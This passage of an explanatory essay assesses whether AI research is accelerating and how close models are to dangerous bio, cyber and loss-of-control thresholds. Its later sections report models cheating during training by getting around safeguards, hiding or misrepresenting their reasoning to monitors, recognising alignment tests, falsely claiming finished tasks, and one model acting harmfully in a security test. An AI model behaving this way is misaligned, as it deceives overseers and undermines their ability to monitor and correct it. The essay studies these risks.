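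The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model by when most employees could start using it, so that it could be placed on the same timeline as public models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
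| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team was not unanimous. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

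Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

A single large jump by Anthropic, unlike a change in pace, would not affect later gaps. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make this argument hard to maintain. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

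METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

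The 80% figure is the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the report important partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind that finding either.

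Anthropic's own figures give some support to the size of the speed-up. In August it said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

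### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra estimates that they have to improve two and a half to three times as fast. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use imply about 3.2 times as fast, because in their figures algorithms account for only about 45% of the growth in effective compute. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, Cotra then uses a range of two to three.

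Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. That would mean each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than ten times as many staff.

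In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave reasons to distrust such surveys, including small samples, question wording and how badly people judge their own speed.

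Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or about 80% of a doubling in proportional terms (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

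Lifland and colleagues then reran their model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. In most of these, AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved somewhat later.

However, the model had given a very low probability to what METR then reported, and the histories left after filtering all come from that unlikely range. The model may therefore be wrong in ways that filtering cannot correct. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, and several do not depend on progress accelerating further.

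Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, is less sure than Lifland and colleagues that the loop will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks separately how much research labour a better model supplies, how much that labour achieves without more computing power, and how much better the next model becomes as a result. Davidson now thinks better models supply much more labour than expected, but has mostly kept the same views on the other two questions. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but they do not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace.

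Davidson also notes that the faster progress is still evidence even if AI did not cause it. In that case, progress has become easier for some other reason, and the same amount of research now yields more, which would also strengthen the loop. The exception is if Anthropic sped up its hiring or its spending on experiments.

### Whether extra experiments explain the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings but later came to think that the exception applied. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

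Anthropic would have had a good reason to give its researchers more compute. When AI helps researchers program their ideas faster, each of them can use more computing power, so a sensible company supplies it. If the company raises labour and experimental compute by the same factor, then by Greenblatt's exponents, 55% of the resulting speed-up comes from labour and 45% from compute. That would reduce METR's 80% to 44% for AI itself, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

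One reply is that this depends on how cheaply the company can get computing power. Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic would otherwise have had to take them from training or from paying customers. If each additional chip cost more than the last, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI's share would be closer to METR's figure. Another reply is that AI still caused the speed-up indirectly if the extra experiments were worth running only because of AI.

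The split does matter for what happens next, because the more of the acceleration came from extra experiments, the less likely it is to continue. A company that uses a third of its chips for experiments can at most triple that number without buying more, and no company can keep multiplying its spending for long.

Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become anything like seven or ten times faster. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up of labour makes software progress 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast. A company would have to lose 91% of its experimental compute to cancel that gain. If the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 90% of its experimental compute to losing its best models, and Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would disagree.

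OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older one. On the same assumptions, that implies researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 10% to 12% faster. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because it leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. It also comes from another company, and METR's warnings about surveys apply to it as much as to the Slack polls. But people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel, so the figure is a good reason to treat tenfold as near the top of the plausible range.

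Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind as further evidence. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in public tests, even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI-assisted research determined which company leads, the company with the most of it should have pulled ahead. But Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic may have stronger unreleased models, so the public rankings are weak evidence on this question.

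Another objection is that even the full speed-up would not lead to superintelligence. METR's evidence concerns AI research, but many people who expect slow progress think the later steps depend on collecting data in other fields, which automating AI research would not provide. Tadepalli finds this plausible and observes that nothing in METR's report should change these people's minds.

The best evidence against the objection comes from outside METR's report, in the Remote Labor Index. The highest success rate on its freelance projects, few of which relate to AI research, rose steeply over much the same period as Anthropic's acceleration. The objection also gives less support to scepticism about dangerous AI than to scepticism about superintelligence, because AI research that moves too fast for humans to oversee is already one of the dangers.

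### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model, this would put λ/β between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam argued that ideas keep getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

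In the equation, if S doubles every year, λ is 1 and β is 1.25, research labour has to grow about 2.4-fold each year to keep the pace of progress constant. No company can increase its staff at that rate for long, so AI could take over more and more of the research while progress stayed at the same pace.

METR's result directly addresses part of this. METR measured how fast the models actually improved, which already reflects any increase in difficulty, and found that the pace had risen. Naam may still be right that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, but there is now a sign of acceleration at Anthropic.

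A single doubling of the pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, however. Suppose that AI raised research labour tenfold in one step, and that λ was 1 and β 1.25. Software would at first improve ten times as fast, but the extra speed would fade as ideas got harder to find, and would be gone once S had grown about sixfold. A year of unusually fast progress could therefore reflect either a temporary boost like this one or the early part of a runaway. The way to tell them apart would be to check whether the pace keeps rising as AI does more of the work.

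Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Past data, which Naam had to use, may be a poor guide to how strong the loop will become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. A loop that looks weak while people do most of the research could therefore become much stronger when they do little of it, unless the last tenth of the work is something AI cannot learn.

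Naam may be right about OpenAI. Its slow progress on its internal research tasks is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's acceleration. The companies may really differ, or well-specified tests may overstate progress. Naam also said that the whole field needs better data, and few people disagree.

### Tests of AI at AI research

Epoch AI has also tested directly whether models can do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent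 one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar weakness. Agents were given two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, but the result agrees with METR's account of Anthropic, where AI mostly carries out people's ideas.

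*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), points the other way. It measures research taste, the skill of choosing which experiment to run next. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent ran them every time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

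This result matters because computing power for experiments is the main thing that could limit the loop. Getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment is like having 2.3 times as many chips for research, which in Greenblatt's formula would make software improve about 45% faster. The gain would be smaller at Anthropic if its own researchers choose experiments better than the recruited experts did. The doubling also cannot continue for long, since even a researcher who always chose the best experiment would still have to run it.

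The three studies' findings are more compatible than they first appear. A model can be good at choosing which known ideas to test, and quick at testing them, without being able to produce an idea as good as the best recent human one. If current models are like this, AI can speed up research considerably, but people still supply the most valuable part, and the speed-up is limited by how many good ideas they have. Epoch's test would be worth repeating every few months with a method too new for the models to know about. If a model matched the human gain, that would remove the strongest direct evidence for this limit.

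### What each outcome does to later gaps

The growth figures used earlier imply that each doubling of effective compute adds about four points to the ECI, so the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 corresponds to about 3.3 doublings. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and the next 13-point gain takes a year. The table shows how long each later 13-point gain would take.

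| Gap | If λ/β is 1.25 | If λ/β is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 21 months |
| Third | 5 months | 38 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 66 months |

With λ/β at 1.25, Rudi C's assumption fails badly. A company that released a new generation every year would produce larger and larger gaps, until it met some limit that the equation leaves out. With λ/β at 0.8, ten years would bring fewer than four such gaps from software alone. Growth in the number of chips would add more, and steady growth would eventually make progress steady too. Equal gaps would then depend on companies continuing to multiply their spending until 2036, which they can hardly do.

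AI could also speed up research once and then not speed it up any further. If METR's doubling lasted without growing, the gaps between yearly generations would again be equal, but twice as large as before. If the true effect were closer to the 10% that the OpenAI survey implies, the gaps would be about 10% larger than before, and the sceptic's assumption would still be nearly correct.

So a sceptic has to argue that the feedback loop is weak, which METR's report has made harder but has not ruled out. Even a weak loop may not help the sceptic's case much if it weakens only after a period of fast progress. Progress made during a temporary speed-up still counts fully towards the total, and a model that becomes dangerous in that period stays dangerous even if the next generation improves little.

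## How capable a system must be to be dangerous

Rudi C's argument holds only if the dangerous level of capability is well above today's models, but Rudi C never said where that level was. AI companies have since defined such levels for misuse and for automated research, and several models have reached the lower ones. There is no agreed level for loss of control, and the judgement that models are safe depends mostly on what they cannot yet do.

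### One gain, several possible thresholds

Suppose, for simplicity, that models become dangerous at a particular ECI score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Another gain of 13 points, the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, would produce a model that scores 187. That model would be dangerous if the threshold were 180, but it would still be 13 points short if the threshold were 200.

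If T is the dangerous level, C the present score and g the yearly gain, the time left in years is

t = (T − C)/g

The table gives the year in which models would reach each of four possible levels at different paces of progress, counting from December 2026. The first pace is that of reasoning models, the second is that of the models before them, and the last is the one Rudi C expected.

| Dangerous level | 14 points a year | 6 points a year | 3.3 points a year |
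|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 200 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 220 | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 240 | 2031 | 2037 | 2046 |

Even if we knew the exact pace of progress, we couldn't predict the year without knowing the dangerous level. The date differs between the top and bottom rows by about four years at the fastest pace, ten at the middle one and 18 at the slowest. Slower progress therefore makes the date both later and harder to predict. If the dangerous level were equally likely to be anywhere from 180 to 240, the chance of reaching it by December 2036 would be 45% even at Rudi C's pace. A sceptic can put the range higher, but needs a reason other than the size of past gaps.

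A single score is also too crude a measure of danger, because a model might be able to help a hacker break into computer networks years before it could evade its developers' control. Companies therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of danger.

### Help with biological weapons

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, like GPT-5.4 before it, as High in this category when it released the model in April 2026. This was a decision about which safeguards to apply, and it does not mean that anyone had seen a novice make a weapon with the model's help.

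Most of the evidence comes from written questions about laboratory work. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model OpenAI compared beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. But on 108 questions about errors planted in common laboratory protocols, every model did worse than a group of 19 scientists with doctorates, whose consensus answers scored 54%. A third set covered practical knowledge that people usually learn only by doing the work or asking those who have. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% on it, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, scored slightly above.

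SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions. On its knowledge tests, the later version outscored all the human experts. Both versions usually refused to give detailed practical help with dangerous requests, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals. SecureBio was more concerned about experts planning something sophisticated than about novices. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests.

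None of these tests measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it. An uplift trial does, by giving similar people the same task and letting only some of them use the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's uplift trials had produced concerning results and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Amodei was defending the company's safety record and gave no figures. Still, the remark is relevant to the 2023 argument, because it suggests that someone thought the models might help with making such weapons.

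### Help with cyber attacks

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, a level it had already assigned to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A model is High if it removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating the search for useful flaws. It would be Critical if, with no human help, it could find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It would also be Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the general goal.

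GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and comparing the two is a good test of how much a small capability gap can matter near a threshold.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks, share solved at least once | 73% | 93% |
| Long attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, average success | 9% | 26% |
| UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, success at first attempt | 52% | 67% |
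| The institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network | never completed | completed once in 10 attempts |

The last task would take an expert about 20 hours. One success in ten could be luck, and the margins of error on the institute's expert-level tasks overlap, but all four results are in the same direction. Irregular found that each success in its long scenarios cost 2.7 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.5. It concluded that GPT-5.5 significantly helps novices and moderately skilled attackers find and exploit flaws.

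The institute thought its result might mean that GPT-5.5 could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help, once given access to it. However, the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on one that imitated an industrial control system. The institute also limited how much text the model could use in each attempt. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might have done better.

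OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating for GPT-5.5 mainly because of a test on real, well-defended software such as web browsers. The model searched for flaws for several days and found promising ones, but never turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. This weakness is much narrower than the lack of agency Rudi C described in 2023, and OpenAI's next few models could plausibly overcome it. OpenAI also warns that its tests give only a lower bound on the model's ability, since better software around the model or longer runs could reveal more.

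### When AI research becomes too fast

Companies disagree about what to measure when they assess AI's ability to do research. OpenAI measures skill, and its High threshold is that of a capable mid-career research engineer, which GPT-5.5 did not reach. The model scored about 50% on a set of real faults in OpenAI's experiments that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. The best of the three models OpenAI compared, which was not GPT-5.5, scored 5.8% on 20 harder problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

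Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, has a threshold based on results instead. In the early 2026 version, models reached it if they compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic then clarified that it meant capabilities.

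The two readings give very different answers. If Cotra's guess that AI speeds up research labour tenfold is right, Anthropic passed the productivity version of the threshold long ago. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at the company has roughly doubled would put it only near the capabilities version, and AI did not cause all of that acceleration. Anthropic had changed the threshold again by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, so a statement that a model is above or below the threshold means little unless it specifies the version.

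A threshold based on results is hard to misread once the company has crossed it, but by then the fast progress has already begun. A skill threshold can give earlier warning if the tests are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model misread some detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. But METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone, and relied partly on information from Anthropic.

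Companies' own assurances on this point have been weak. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may have been correct, but outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's argument.

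### Why loss of control has seemed unlikely so far

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low. It considered the risk low because the models were unlikely to be good at doing harm secretly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations, and because the company would probably stop most of the harmful things they might try.

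Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in mid-July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

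This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

For the period up to mid-2026, the review supports Rudi C. Three years after the comment, outside experts still thought that the main protection against a model escaping control was that it wasn't good enough. The trouble is that this protection wears out as models improve. A rough calculation shows how fast:

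risk = (chance that a model tries) × (chance that it is able) × (chance that nobody stops it)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to cause harm, a 1% chance of being able to, and a 30% chance of getting past its developers' defences. The risk is then 0.03%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause harm and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.5%, fifty times as high. To bring it back to 0.03%, developers would have to reduce the chance that the model tries from 10% to 0.2%, or the chance that it gets past their defences from 30% to 0.6%. The chance of getting past the defences would probably rise as well, since a more capable model should be better at avoiding detection.

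If a finding of low risk depends on weak capabilities, it covers only the models the reviewers considered. Each stronger model needs a new assessment, and at some point developers will need good evidence that the model would not try to do harm. Good behaviour so far is not enough, because Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully against a real software project in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

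That evidence is getting harder to collect because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not think GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than the older models it had tested. But a model's good behaviour when it suspects a test is little evidence of how it behaves at other times.

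Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. This uncertainty weakens confident claims that the threshold is close and, equally, confident claims that the next ten years are safe.

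### Why capable models might still do little harm

A sceptic can accept all these test results and still doubt that a catastrophe will follow. Companies have sold models at OpenAI's High level for months, and no catastrophe has happened. Few people want to cause mass deaths, and most of those who do are incompetent, disorganised or caught. A model that answers laboratory questions well can't supply the materials or the manual skill. A system that escaped its makers would still need computers to run on and money to pay for them. To gain power over people, it would also need some way to act in the physical world. Defenders can prevent a catastrophe by blocking any one of the necessary steps.

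How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten years is about 2%. If AI raises each group's chance tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the ten-year chance rises to 18%. Most decades would still pass without a catastrophe, so several years without one after a model crossed the threshold would not show that crossing it was harmless. The sceptic could also be right that a catastrophe is unlikely this decade even if AI that could enable one already exists.

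Defences improve too. A software company has full access to its own code and can start looking for flaws earlier than an attacker, using the same model. OpenAI encourages this with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives security professionals versions of its models with fewer safeguards. If defenders regularly get new abilities several months before attackers do, better models could make important software safer.

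However, finding a flaw in software protects an organisation only once it has installed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute built its simulated networks around weaknesses such as unpatched software, careless settings and reused passwords, which people have known how to fix for decades but often don't. Slow adoption, which sceptics cite as a reason to expect little change from AI, delays defences as much as it delays other changes. Defences against biological threats are also slow, because vaccines have to be tested and manufactured.

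Companies can also restrict who uses a model and what it will help with. This is the most direct response to misuse, and Amodei's account of blocked attempts suggests that it sometimes works. But a company can restrict only the models it controls. Smaller models that anyone can download have trailed the leading models by about a year on some general tests, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Restricting access therefore delays misuse, which is valuable if people use the time to prepare. It does not address automated research or loss of control, since both can begin inside the company.

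The opposing view is strongest for biological attacks by novices, which need the most practical skill, and for takeovers, which need the most steps. It is weakest for attacks on poorly defended computer networks, where almost every step takes place on a computer, though a single successful attack would usually be much less than a catastrophe. The uncertain cases are large coordinated attacks on hospitals, power grids or banks, where an attacker could run many copies of a model at once.

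### Models that staff fear to release

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

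The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models get better at cheating during reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. In April, OpenAI had found the opposite trend in a related ability. When told to follow rules about how to write its reasoning, GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.2% of very long samples, less often than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2. If both accounts are right, a safeguard that looked dependable in the spring had become much less dependable by the autumn.

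An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility covers training and internal use as well as release. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous interviews are weaker evidence than a test. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and Mills could not show readers the models' behaviour. But the interviewees had seen systems that outsiders had not, and neither company disputed their account in its reply. A sceptic could fairly answer that withholding a model shows that a safeguard worked.

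Outsiders should also account for withheld models when they estimate the distance to a threshold. The score of 174 in the example above is for a publicly available model, but according to Mills's sources, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. For automated research and loss of control, outsiders should measure the distance from those models, because the companies already use them in their own work.

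## How forecasters weigh the null hypothesis

Rudi C took "no dangerous AI this decade" as the null hypothesis and wrote that years of arguments had not overturned it. But a hypothesis can be improbable even if many arguments have failed to overturn it. To say how likely dangerous AI is, a forecaster needs a starting probability and some idea of how far the evidence should move it. Several people have tried to provide both, and enough of their forecasts can now be checked to show which way they tend to err.

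### Null hypotheses and the burden of proof

In a statistical test, researchers keep the null hypothesis unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is usually that the drug does nothing. With only ten patients, researchers will often fail to reject that hypothesis even when the drug works, so they learn little from the result. A prior, by contrast, is a probability, so weak evidence can move it slightly.

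Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 13% chance of arriving within ten years, and a warning sign had a 30% chance of appearing by now if dangerous AI were coming and a 5% chance if it were not. The sign has not appeared. Someone running a test would keep the null hypothesis, but the forecaster's probability should fall only from 13% to 10%.

How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each kind of error. A precaution is worth taking if

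p > C / (e × L)

A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion and a precaution would halve the risk. A $1 billion testing programme is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.02%, but a $1 trillion halt to AI development is worthwhile only above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should support the testing and oppose the halt.

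Rudi C was objecting to regulation. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before accepting a rule that is certain to impose a large burden, but less reasonable before making preparations that impose a small one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with a war over Taiwan in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They say defence planners should prepare for such a war even if they think it unlikely. They add that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose different policies.

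### Why forecasts of advanced AI seem too wild

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how much proof such forecasts need. He put the chance that AI would be able to do all the human work that advances science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky suggested that when a claim seems too wild to believe, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, hardly any start-ups become anything like Google, so a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what makes their start-up different.

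One such view is that AI would make this century extraordinarily important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that the present is unusual even without AI, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. But his own starting figure was only about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of the probability defended in the essay.

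Steady economic growth is a harder objection to answer in forecasts for the next ten years. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that could do all scientific work might raise that to 100% or more. But growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years, and one projection of that longer trend has the economy growing by more than 30% a year starting between 2043 and 2065. Even so, Karnofsky acknowledged that steady modern growth was a reason to be especially doubtful about forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

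The review of past forecasts that Karnofsky used found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. People also object that researchers have always promised AI soon, but one early period of excessive hope justifies only some caution about later forecasts, not dismissing them all.

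In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky describes priors of this sort as mainly a way to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". Used this way, a prior shows only that evidence of ordinary strength ought to be able to persuade people, not that advanced AI is near.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Karnofsky took one of these priors from Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

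The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start it regards every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results.

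When Rudi C wrote in 2023, 67 years had passed since the 1956 Dartmouth conference where the field began. The chance of success in the next year was therefore 1/69, and the chance of failure was 68/69. After one more failure, the chance of another would be 69/70, and so on up to 77/78 for the tenth year. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 68/78 chance of ten straight failures, so the chance of success within ten years was 10/78, or 13%.

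One could also start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to neural networks. That gives 11 years of failure by 2023 and a 10/22, or 45%, chance of success in the next ten. Counting from 1956 treats the early work on logic programs as a fair attempt at AGI, whose failure is evidence about the chances today, whereas counting from 2012 gives that failure almost no weight.

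Both results depend on a strange feature of Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower figure. If f is the chance of success in the first year, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures becomes

P = m / (n + m − 1 + 1/f)

Davidson thought f should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A value of 1 in 300 means about an even chance of AGI within the first 300 years of trying. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2023.

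| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 13% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% |
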